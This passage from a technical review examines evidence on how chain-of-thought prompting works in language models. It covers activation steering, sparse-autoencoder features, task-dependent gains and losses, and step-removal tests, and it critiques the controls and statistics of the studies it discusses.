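The 2025 counts are averages over all the tokens the model writes, which makes the different-text problem worse. Suppose a number always activates 830,000 neurons and any other token 780,000. "The answer is 30." has one number among its five tokens, so its average is 790,000. The three written steps of the egg problem have nine numbers among eighteen tokens, so their average is 805,000. The average rises by 15,000 even though the model processes each kind of token the same way in both texts.

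The mix of tokens could also explain part of the contrast between tasks. Direct answers contain a number for GSM8K, a letter for AQuA, and "yes" or "no" for coin problems. Yang and colleagues compared probabilities at the phrase "answer is" in both conditions and found that the model's predictions were more certain after a chain of thought. Counting neurons at that phrase would have been a fairer comparison, though the text before it would still have differed.

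A count of active neurons also doesn't show which ones they are. Two runs can activate the same number of neurons with none in common, or activate nearly the same neurons and differ in how many are just above zero.

### Holding the text constant

The texts in these comparisons differ in more than the presence of steps.

| Study | Direct run | Explained run |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The question alone | Three worked examples with steps, then the question |
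| Dura and colleagues | One example with only its answer, the question, "The answer is" | A different example with steps, the question, the model's own steps |
| Yang and colleagues (2024) and Yang and colleagues (2025) | Four examples with only their answers, the question, a short answer | The same kind of examples with steps, the question, the model's own steps |

The most direct control gives the model the same steps in both runs and changes only the instruction. For the egg problem, both prompts would contain "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19." One would include an instruction to reason from these steps, and the other an instruction to ignore them and answer immediately. If the two runs depended on different components, the written results couldn't explain the difference, because both prompts would contain them. None of the four studies in the table includes this control.

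None of them matches the length of the text either. Replacing the steps with an equally long passage about egg farming would show which differences come from length alone. Testing a bare list of the results, "24, 19", would also help. If the same heads became active for the list as for the full steps, they would probably be responding to the results, regardless of the surrounding argument.

The third control is to test whether components are necessary in both runs. Of these studies, only Dura and colleagues disabled the same components in both. Chen and colleagues' reverse swaps test necessity only in the run with worked examples, and neither set of neuron counts tests it.

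Some interventions, such as steering and back-patching, need only one text. Back-patching copies activations from a higher layer to a lower layer in a run on the same text. Pan and colleagues describe how Biran and colleagues (2024) used it on questions that require two linked facts, such as which city Ada's employer is in. The model may identify the employer, "Northco", only in its upper layers, after the layers that look up a company's location have already run. Copying the activations down lets those layers run again with that information, and it corrected some wrong answers without any written steps.

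In those cases, the model already had the components it needed, and writing "Northco" would also have given those components the first result in time. This supports the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis, at least for questions that combine two facts. Pan and colleagues also describe work by Yu and colleagues (2025), who added a mechanism that lets lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions. The mechanism substantially improved accuracy on such questions.

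## Turning step-by-step behaviour on and off from inside the model

Steering means changing a model's activations while it writes. In the simplest form, a researcher picks a direction **v** in the activations of one layer and adds a multiple of it:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here **h** is the list of activations for one token and α sets the steering strength. A negative α suppresses the feature instead of adding it. Steering lets a researcher keep the prompt the same, which the transplant studies did not do. It is therefore well suited to testing the circuit hypothesis, which predicts that activating the right components will improve direct answers.

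### Finding a feature before the first word

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Beyond Chain-of-Thought*, looked for features that explanation-first prompting activates. One of their prompts told the model to give the answer without explanations. The other asked it to think step by step and listed three stages to go through. They ran both prompts on 1,000 training questions from GSM8K and recorded one layer's activations during the first pass of the response, before the model had written anything. A sparse autoencoder turned these activations into feature strengths, and each feature *k* received a difference score:

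Δ*z*ₖ = μₖ(explain) − μₖ(direct)

Here μₖ is the feature's average strength over all the questions. If a feature averages 0.9 under the step-by-step prompt and 0.2 under the direct one, its score is 0.7. He and colleagues took the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, as candidates.

A high score shows only that a feature responds to the prompt, so He and colleagues tested the candidates' effects by adding them one at a time on training questions. They kept those that consistently helped. They used one feature in each of two Llama models, five in each of two Qwen models and ten in each of two Gemma models, so only the Llama results support their claim about a single feature.

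In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers raised the feature's signal by 15 times its average size, but only during the first pass. The model wrote everything after the first token without further intervention.

### Accuracy and length rise together

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and, in brackets, the average number of tokens generated. The steered runs used the direct-answer prompt.

| Model | Direct | Steered | Chain of thought |
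|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering a single feature for a single token closed 89% of the gap between direct answering and chain of thought. Steering randomly chosen active features from the same layer gave 26.1% accuracy on average over ten runs, with 29 tokens per response, so steering an arbitrary active feature doesn't produce the gain.

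He and colleagues conclude that the model has an internal reasoning mode and that a step-by-step prompt is only one way to activate it. They emphasise that steering gave much of the benefit of chain of thought with far fewer tokens. But the steered runs were much longer than the direct ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrote nearly five times as much when steered, and even the Qwen models wrote out coherent steps, although their prompt contained a command to switch off written reasoning.

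Llama-3.3-70B's shorter outputs averaged 53 tokens, enough for eight steps such as "4 × 6 = 24.", which takes six tokens if each number and symbol counts as one. Wei and colleagues had already found that terse worked examples keep much of the benefit of longer ones. The model could therefore have gone from 268 tokens to 53 by leaving out connecting words, without doing any more of the calculation internally.

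### A trigger or a substitute

The feature might make the model write steps that then improve the answer, or it might make the model calculate better whether or not it writes anything. Only the second would support the circuit hypothesis over the computation hypothesis. Wang and Zhou had already shown, by trying different first tokens, that a model doesn't need a step-by-step prompt. The results from He and colleagues also show this, but they leave open whether the model needs to write the steps.

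Several of their results support the idea that steering triggers step-by-step reasoning. In an example from Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the most probable first token from a dollar sign or a number such as 16 or 12 to "Let", a common opening for a worked solution. Steering the single feature worked best at the first token and had almost no effect soon afterwards, when a direct answer might already be finished. The effect of steering ten features together faded more gradually, and the resulting text was longer.

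The feature's natural activity also fits this reading. On 200 GSM8K samples, He and colleagues measured the feature's peak strength within the first 20 tokens. It averaged 0.10 with the step-by-step prompt and 0.01 with the direct one. The correlation between prompt and strength was 0.14, which is statistically significant, but the choice of prompt accounted for only about 2% of the variation. With either prompt, the feature was no stronger before correct answers than before wrong ones. He and colleagues interpret the feature as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode, not as a measure of how well it reasons.

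Adding the feature to runs that already used the step-by-step prompt helped little. On GSM8K, four of the six models changed by less than 1.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B gained 4.8 points with slightly shorter outputs, which is the best hint that the feature does more than make the model write more. Gemma-3-4B gained about as much but needed 20% more tokens. A small effect would be expected whether the feature is a trigger, since the model is already writing steps, or a substitute, since the prompt has already activated it. He and colleagues give the second explanation.

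They also tested a reasoning model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| Test | Direct | Steered | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.8% (66) | 74.8% (651) | 77.4% (694) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.3% (105) | 41.4% (3,742) | 42.9% (3,573) |
| Ordering three objects | 41.6% (26) | 96.4% (294) | 98.4% (495) |

Here the steered runs on GSM8K and GPQA were about as long as ordinary chains of thought and nearly as accurate. On GPQA, steering raised accuracy by seven points while the model wrote about 36 times as much. These results are what we would expect if the feature triggers step-by-step writing, and they don't suggest that it replaces the written steps.

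Suppressing the feature while a model explains could distinguish the two readings only if the text stayed the same, because suppressing it also stops the model from writing steps.

### Steering that leaves the length unchanged

A comparison in the revised version of the paper comes closer to the needed test. He and colleagues built an ordinary steering direction without a sparse autoencoder, by averaging the activations at the last token of each prompt and subtracting one average from the other:

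**v** = mean(**h**, explain) − mean(**h**, direct)

They added this direction at the first token in three models. When the output stayed the same length, accuracy rose by 0 to 5.2 points, compared with 25 to 66 points from the selected features on GSM8K in the same models, so most of the benefit was missing without additional text.

This is evidence for a trigger, but not proof. The averaged direction may have failed to activate whatever the selected features activate, which would explain why both the longer text and the better calculation were missing. To separate the two, a researcher would need to activate the feature that works while preventing the model from writing steps.

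*Learning to Ponder* (2025) describes a similar direction, obtained by contrasting prompts containing "Let's think step by step" with prompts containing "The answer is" and meant to push a model toward deliberate reasoning. But a model is about to write an answer after "The answer is" and a sentence after "Let's think step by step". The direction may therefore represent little more than which kind of token comes next.

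A clean test would limit the output to the length of a direct answer. For the egg problem, the prompt could end with "The answer is", and the researcher would measure the probability of 30 with and without steering. Steering should raise that probability if it substitutes for the written steps, but not if it only triggers them. The researcher should also check that the model wrote no abbreviated steps, because even 16 tokens are enough for "4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. 19 + 11 =".

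He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19 of 32. If a researcher steers there only at the last token of the prompt, the model has 13 layers left to calculate differently before it must give the answer. This test should therefore also steer at the tokens of the question and at some earlier layers. Otherwise, a null result could just mean that the feature was turned on too late to affect the answer.

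To test the written steps separately, a researcher could save the text from a steered run, remove its final answer and give the rest to the unsteered model. If the unsteered model did as well as the steered one, the text would be enough to explain the gain. Steering the first token could also affect the answer directly, because later passes can attend to the altered activations at that position. The replay would show how much this direct effect adds.

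*S3-CoT* (2026) investigates whether a direction in the activations controls the length of an explanation, using models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. If a direction made a model write more without making it calculate, researchers could use it to measure how much of the gain comes from extra tokens alone. That share would probably be small, since filler tokens produce only modest gains.

### Cut-off answers on GPQA

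On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, all six of the main models scored lower with chain of thought than when answering directly. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the test depends less on multi-step reasoning, but the output lengths point to another cause.

| Model | Direct | Chain of thought | Average length of chain-of-thought output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.7% | 20.7% | 423 tokens |
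| Llama-3.3-70B | 41.9% | 19.7% | 495 tokens |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.7% | 15.6% | 508 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.8% | 18.8% | 510 tokens |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.8% | 26.2% | 291 tokens |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.3% | 24.4% | 404 tokens |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. Four of the models scored well below that with chain of thought, probably because responses were cut off before reaching an answer and counted as wrong. Qwen3-4B's outputs averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that the software stopped nearly all of them at 512, though He and colleagues don't state a limit.

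Two other results support this interpretation. The reasoning model, which wrote more than 3,500 tokens per GPQA question, did better with chain of thought than without it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B scored 37.9% on the same GPQA questions with chain of thought and a limit of 16,384 tokens, whereas He and colleagues measured 24.4%. The prompts also differed, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

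We therefore can't conclude from the GPQA scores that explaining does harm, or that steering beats it. The same problem may affect some of the GSM8K results. Qwen3-4B's chains of thought on GSM8K averaged 421 tokens with a standard deviation of 101, so a limit of 512 would have cut off many of them and made steering look equal to chain of thought. The Llama results are less likely to be affected, because their outputs averaged 234 and 268 tokens and seldom came close to 512.

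### Features that follow the vocabulary of reasoning

Ma and colleagues question whether features found by such comparisons represent reasoning. Written reasoning often contains words such as "wait", "first" and "let", so a feature that merely detects one of these words will also be more active in reasoning text. Steering that feature could make the model write the word and then continue the way texts containing that word usually do.

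Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to capture individual words better than reasoning. If the features' directions are at right angles, the penalty on active features reduces every feature strength by λ/2, where λ is the penalty's weight, and sets those below λ/2 to zero. Suppose that λ/2 is 1 and a typical word contributes a strength of 5 along one direction, which the autoencoder reduces to 4. The reasoning also has a total strength of 5, but it varies so much from text to text that it is spread over 100 directions, with a typical strength of 0.5 in each. Most of these strengths are below 1, so the autoencoder sets them to zero. Measured by squared strength, it keeps 64% of the word and only about 1% of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues stress that this simplified model motivates their experiments and doesn't fully describe how autoencoders train.

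They compared 64-token passages of written reasoning with passages of ordinary web text. They ranked features by the difference in their average strength between the two kinds of text, divided by the standard deviation, and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. The main experiments covered 14 combinations.

In the first test, token injection, Ma and colleagues found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of them into the web text. Inserting three tokens into a passage of 64 doesn't turn it into reasoning, so a feature that tracked reasoning should hardly respond. But 45% to 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination. That range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and is based on the most effective of eight ways to insert the words. Counting only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range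 was 23% to 66%.

They then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each combination, 248 in total, and used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test whether each feature responded specifically to reasoning. For each one, Gemini proposed a description of what the feature detected, wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text in ways meant to keep it inactive. None of the 248 features passed the test.

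One feature was active in a worked solution for how many stickers Jane has left after giving away four of seven. It was also active in sentences about someone who "first comprehensively filtered the water supply" and then "thoroughly inspected the storage tanks". When Gemini rewrote the sticker problem to remove the first person and words such as "effectively", the feature was inactive, although the subtraction was the same. Another feature was active in text about packing china "separately" and "individually".

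This standard is demanding because Gemini could try for up to ten rounds, with five texts of each kind per round. Some of its supposedly non-reasoning texts also describe plans with ordered steps, which one could reasonably call reasoning. It would help to know how often a feature with an undisputed meaning, such as one that detects French text, passes the same test. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Reasoning may be spread over many features, or a feature may respond both to typical words and to something about the reasoning.

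### Whether the controls answer the critique

Ma and colleagues list He and colleagues' paper among those that interpret features in this way, but did not test its features. They examined a closely related model, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, 83% of the features responded to inserted words with one dataset and 67% with the other, and none of the 37 remaining features they examined passed the second test. This makes it more likely that He and colleagues' feature also responds to certain words, but the two groups used different layers and autoencoders. He and colleagues also kept only features that improved accuracy when added, while Ma and colleagues selected theirs by the difference in activity alone.

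He and colleagues answered part of the critique by testing other wordings. They tried prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B to think carefully, to explain how it got the answer, or to solve the problem carefully. All three activated the feature, sometimes more strongly than the step-by-step prompt, so it doesn't depend on the phrase "Let's think step by step". But all three, like the step-by-step prompt, also told the model to end with "Therefore, the answer is". The direct prompt didn't, so the feature could be responding to the requested format. Adding that instruction to the direct prompt would test this.

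The random-feature control shows that the choice of feature matters, which Ma and colleagues' account also predicts. A feature that makes "Let" more likely would raise accuracy far more than a random one, because "Let" leads into a worked solution. The missing comparison is an unsteered run in which the researcher supplies "Let" as the first word of the answer. Kojima and colleagues' results suggest that the word alone could be enough to raise accuracy, since the opening word "First," worked almost as well as their best phrase. If "Let" alone brought Llama-3.1-8B close to 73.3%, most of the steering result could be explained without a reasoning mode.

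To control strategies such as backtracking and checking, *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first deliberately selects the features that make keywords for each strategy more likely, which excludes more than 99% of all features. This is sensible for controlling what a model writes, but as evidence about a circuit it has the weakness that Ma and colleagues describe, because the selection guarantees that the features are connected with the words.

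Ma and colleagues ran a small experiment steering Gemma-3-12B with three features. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the feature, and none of the features improved results on a mathematics competition. This doesn't contradict the gains He and colleagues found, because the model was already writing a chain of thought, and they also found little benefit in that case. The steering strength was also twice the highest activity seen in reasoning text, which may have damaged the output.

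### Steering with other aims

Researchers have also steered models toward better reasoning without sparse autoencoders. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) lists several such methods, including GLoRE, which elicits long chains of thought, and ReBalance, which adjusts the steering as the model writes to prevent too much or too little thinking. These methods act on the chain itself, so any gain from them raises the same question about the written steps, as does the gain from Kim and colleagues' conversational feature, which made the model check its work more often. The paper also mentions role vectors, which steer a model toward a particular role. Researchers could apply these to direct answers to test the writer hypothesis without any persona text in the prompt.

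A failure to steer is weak evidence that a feature or mechanism doesn't exist. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen and Cox (2026) tried to steer three models to admit when a hint in the prompt had influenced their answer. This worked reliably only in the largest, Gemma-3 12B, where it worked across different kinds of hints and datasets. A length-controlled test of He and colleagues' feature would therefore need several models, and each should first show the usual gain when it is free to write.

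Steering can also change whether a model uses a step that is already in the text. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) altered a step in a chain of thought, then steered the activations at that step's tokens along a direction linked to whether the model uses a step. When the model had ignored the altered step and answered correctly, adding the direction could make it use the step. When the model had followed the altered step to a wrong answer, subtracting the direction could make it ignore the step and answer correctly. The text was the same with and without steering, so neither its wording nor its length can explain the change. The result suggests that a written step can affect the answer, as the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis requires, but that the model's internal state determines whether it does.

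## Where explaining helps, and what changes in models trained to reason

The hypotheses also differ about which tasks explaining should help with. If explaining adds computation, it should help most on tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one. If it makes the model imitate a more careful or competent person, it should help on a wider range of tasks, because such a person also remembers more facts and reads more closely. The circuit hypothesis predicts no particular pattern unless it specifies what the extra components do.

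### Mostly mathematics and logic

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in all.

| Kind of task | Average gain from chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 points |
| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 points |
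| All other kinds together | 0.7 points |

They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Explaining first raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. It made little or no difference on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension. They checked that the direct answers came early in the response and that their software could find the answers, so format problems are less likely here than in some of the persona studies.

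On MMLU, up to 95% of the total gain from explaining first came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response. This grouping depends partly on what the model did, because an equals sign in the response means that the model calculated. Even so, the gain came almost entirely from cases with a calculation, as the computation hypothesis predicts.

Sprague and colleagues also separated planning from execution. In the egg problem, planning means turning the story into 4 × 6 − 5 + 11, and execution means calculating the answer, 30. Written steps helped mainly with execution, and a model that wrote the plan and left the execution to an ordinary program did better still. This fits the stored-results version of the computation hypothesis, because the intermediate numbers arise during execution. If written steps helped by making the model imitate a careful writer,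 they should have improved planning too.

The lack of a gain on factual questions counts mainly against the version of the writer hypothesis in which explaining makes the model imitate an expert. It is weaker evidence against the version in which the model imitates a careful writer, because someone who doesn't know a fact can't recall it by being careful. The reading tests are stronger evidence against this second version, because they included questions from the American law school admission test, which reward close reading, and explaining hardly helped with them.

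Chain of thought brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue questions, which require linking several facts. That result doesn't fit the computation hypothesis neatly either, though the questions may require few enough links for the models to make them in a single pass.

Later work did find gains on factual questions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models answer single-fact questions they would otherwise almost never get right. Controlled experiments pointed to two causes. The extra tokens helped regardless of their meaning, which fits the extra-positions version of the computation hypothesis, and writing down related facts made the right one easier to retrieve, which is close to the cue account. So a gain on factual questions needn't come from imitating a better writer.

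### Tasks where explaining lowers accuracy

People sometimes do worse at a task when they put their thoughts into words. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chain of thought also makes language models do worse on six kinds of task from psychology where this happens. Chain of thought consistently hurt the models' performance on three of them.

In one of the three tasks, a hidden set of rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings that follow the rules and has to decide whether a new one does too. Half of the new strings follow the rules and the others have one letter changed, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used 100 sets of rules and 4,400 new strings.

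| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On a tenth of the problems, the reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94% when answering directly. These are different models, so the written reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

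The second task was to recognise a face among similar ones, and chain of thought lowered the accuracy of all six models that Liu and colleagues tested. In the third task, models had to learn labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. Explaining made them take up to 331% more rounds to learn all the labels.

A simple version of the writer hypothesis predicts gains here, since a more careful person should classify strings better. People who put their reasoning into words do worse on these tasks, so a defender could reply that the model imitates them. But people also do worse on the other three tasks, where the models did not consistently do worse. For example, people who try to explain how two statements could both be true become less likely to notice that the statements contradict each other, while models generally got better at this task with chain of thought. Liu and colleagues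 think the models benefited from training on a lot of formal logic.

The stored-results version can explain the losses if a written result can also mislead the model. When a model answers directly, attention can compare the new string with all 15 examples at once. When it explains first, it may write down a rule such as "every string starts with T or V" and then apply it. A wrong or incomplete rule can lead to a wrong answer, just as writing 25 for 4 × 6 does in the egg problem. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that language is poorly suited to describing some patterns. Neither explanation is established, because the accuracy figures don't show whether the answers followed the written rules. The losses are evidence against a version in which extra positions always help.

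Newer models also show mixed effects. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped with questions about what someone means in a social setting, where the literal reading is misleading, but hurt on some trick questions and some questions about everyday physics. On those, the model sometimes started with the right answer and reasoned its way to a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on what people in a story know or believe. The models failed more often when their reasoning was longer. Limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the failures, so the length itself seems to do some harm, beyond any tendency of hard questions to cause both long reasoning and wrong answers. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy usually rises with reasoning length up to a point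 and then falls.

### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step" and 25 times with an instruction to answer without explanation or thinking. The table shows how the first instruction changed average accuracy compared with the second.

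| Model | Reasoning model? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4% (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1% |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3% |

Reasoning models may still benefit from writing steps, even though their results changed little. They write a chain of thought before the visible answer, and the survey on reasoning models notes that they may do so even when told to answer directly. Both prompts probably led to written steps, so the comparison mostly measures the effect of the instruction itself. That effect was small and not always positive, which suggests that the words "think step by step" add little by prompting the model to imitate a careful writer. But training may already have made these models imitate as careful a writer as they can.

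The ordinary models also became less consistent on some questions. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right all 25 times fell by 17.2% with step-by-step prompting. Small error rates have a large effect on this measure. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, while one that is right 97% of the time has only a 47% chance. A chain of thought gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so it can raise average accuracy while making the model less reliable on questions it almost always got right before.

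Many ordinary assistants now also write out steps without being asked. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes this to training data full of worked solutions, and suggests that a step-by-step prompt may now interfere with the model's own way of solving a problem.

The instruction can still help a little with factual recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added it to the prompts of four reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B recalled 1.1% more answers on TriviaQA and 1.3% more on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. Three models became less accurate on MATH. This is the reverse of what Sprague and colleagues found for ordinary models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code had taught the reasoning models to write useful steps for such problems without being told to, but it had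 not taught them to search their memory in the same way.

### Existing operations or new attention heads

Training a model to reason could give it new internal mechanisms or teach it to make better use of the ones it has. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights.

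They first trained small sparse autoencoders on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. These sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 categories by their role in the reasoning, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each category, they then found a steering direction that makes the base model write that kind of sentence.

The resulting hybrid works as follows. The base model writes the text, while the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where both would choose the same next token, nothing changes. Where they differ, the reasoning model's activations select a category and the software steers the base model in that direction. Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap this closes:

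recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for three reasoning models that share the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Distillation means training one model to imitate the written reasoning of another.

| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
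| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across three mathematics tests and several model sizes, recovery averaged about 76% for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, and that distillation also adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for distilled models could instead mean that the study did not find the right directions.

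Choosing the category at random reduced recovery from about 77% to 20–28% in the two models Venhoff and colleagues checked, and random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. So it matters which operation the model carries out. It's less certain that the base model does all the problem-solving. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering 5–12% of tokens with a few directions can't pass on the answer. But a choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits, so 30 choices can carry over 100 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the hybrid encodes answers this way, but the small number of steered tokens doesn't rule it out. Letting the base model's own activations select the categories would be a stricter test.

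Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that training brings out new attention heads for reasoning. Training doesn't add heads to a model, and they call a head new if it belongs to the circuit for a task after training but didn't before. They found these circuits by estimating how much the output would change if they replaced the activations passing between two components with those from a contrasting text.

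Distillation and training on worked solutions produced many new heads, most of which remained in use. Reinforcement learning produced few in Qwen models, and these came and went as the reward changed. The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that reinforcement learning mostly reuses what the base model has and that distillation changes more. This also fits what Kim and colleagues found when they rewarded a base model only for correct answers and format, and it began to question and check its own work. The agreement is only partial, though, because reinforcement learning activated many more heads in the small Llama model that Park and colleagues also tested.

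The new heads' contribution to reasoning is also doubtful. Park and colleagues disabled between five and ten of them in two distilled models and tested the models on AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The smaller model's score fell from 30.0% to 26.6% on the 2024 problems, a difference of one problem, and by three problems on the 2025 set. The larger model's score rose from 40.0% to 53.3% on the 2024 set and from 43.3% to 46.6% on the 2025 set. The contrasting texts may explain these mixed results. They set openings such as "Okay, so I have this problem" against openings such as "To determine the", so some of the heads may affect the style of writing instead of the calculation.

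Both studies, like Yao and colleagues' work on small models, mainly compare models with different training, so they don't test the circuit hypothesis directly. Park and colleagues came closer with Qwen3-8B, which has a switch for its thinking mode. They found no heads exclusive to the thinking circuit. Switching thinking off brought in many additional heads, the reverse of what the circuit hypothesis predicts. Disabling some of these raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30.0% to 36.6% but lowered its score on another competition from 67.4% to 61.4%.

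This is evidence against a separate set of heads for reasoning, but only in one model. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B can still write steps in its visible answer, and it scored 81.4% on MATH, so this mode isn't the same as direct answering. A head could also belong to both circuits and matter much more in one of them. Testing that would require disabling the shared heads in both modes.

### Removing one step at a time

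If a reasoning model's answers depend on its written steps, removing a step should sometimes change the answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this on 16 models in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*. They call the share of steps whose removal changes the answer "necessity", and the share of steps that give the same answer on their own "sufficiency". Both tests keep the question in the prompt.

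| Model | Necessity, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Necessity, GSM8K | Sufficiency, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning decorative when it doesn't raise accuracy and removing steps seldom changes the answer. They conclude that most of the models they tested produce decorative reasoning, and that only reinforcement learning on reasoning makes answers really depend on the steps.

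A model may have needed its steps even when necessity is low. In the egg problem, removing "24 − 5 = 19" leaves "19 + 11 = 30", so the answer stays the same. Removing the last step leaves 19, and the model can finish with one easy sum. Necessity would be zero even if the model could never have reached 30 without writing those steps. The test measures whether a finished chain contains redundant information, while the computation hypothesis is about how the model produced the chain.

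Basu and Chakraborty reply to this objection with a calculation that reverses an inequality. They argue that if a chain contains *k* separate routes to the answer, necessity can be at most 1/*k*, so GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would imply an absurd 1,000 or more routes. The inequality gives *k* ≤ 1/0.001, or at most 1,000 routes. Two are enough to explain the result, since removing a step from one leaves the other intact.

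The high figures have a different problem. When o4-mini saw a film review with a single step from its reasoning, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time. The only possible labels are positive and negative, so it would have had to reverse its judgment almost every time. More likely, most of the replies contained no answer that the software could read. Kimi K2.5 scored 0% when it answered directly on the same reviews, which suggests a similar fault. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that the model can't answer without steps, but even guessing should be right about half the time. In another test, correcting the software that reads the answers lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%.

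The claim about reinforcement learning is even less certain because the DeepSeek-R1 models in the study are distilled, the type that Venhoff and colleagues contrast with models trained by reinforcement learning. Basu and Chakraborty also use the behavior of Grok-4's reasoning version to classify it as lacking such training, which makes the argument partly circular.

They also measured attention from the answer token to the steps in three smaller models, first with the sentences in their real order and then with them shuffled. They calculated a drop in attention for each version, and the table shows how many percentage points larger the drop was with the real order. Each figure comes from 50 examples.

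| Task | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Common sense | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Science (ARC Challenge) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty treat differences of at least 7 points as a sign that the model reads the content of its steps, and conclude that DeepSeek's reasoning model does so most. But its average difference is 9.8 points, slightly below Qwen3-8B's 10, so that conclusion depends on the film reviews. In the two larger models, the differences are also smaller for GSM8K than for most other tasks, although written steps help most in mathematics. A model can attend to a step without its answer depending on it. Qwen3-0.6B had no difference on GSM8K, yet removing steps changed its answer 55% of the time.

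### When the answer settles early

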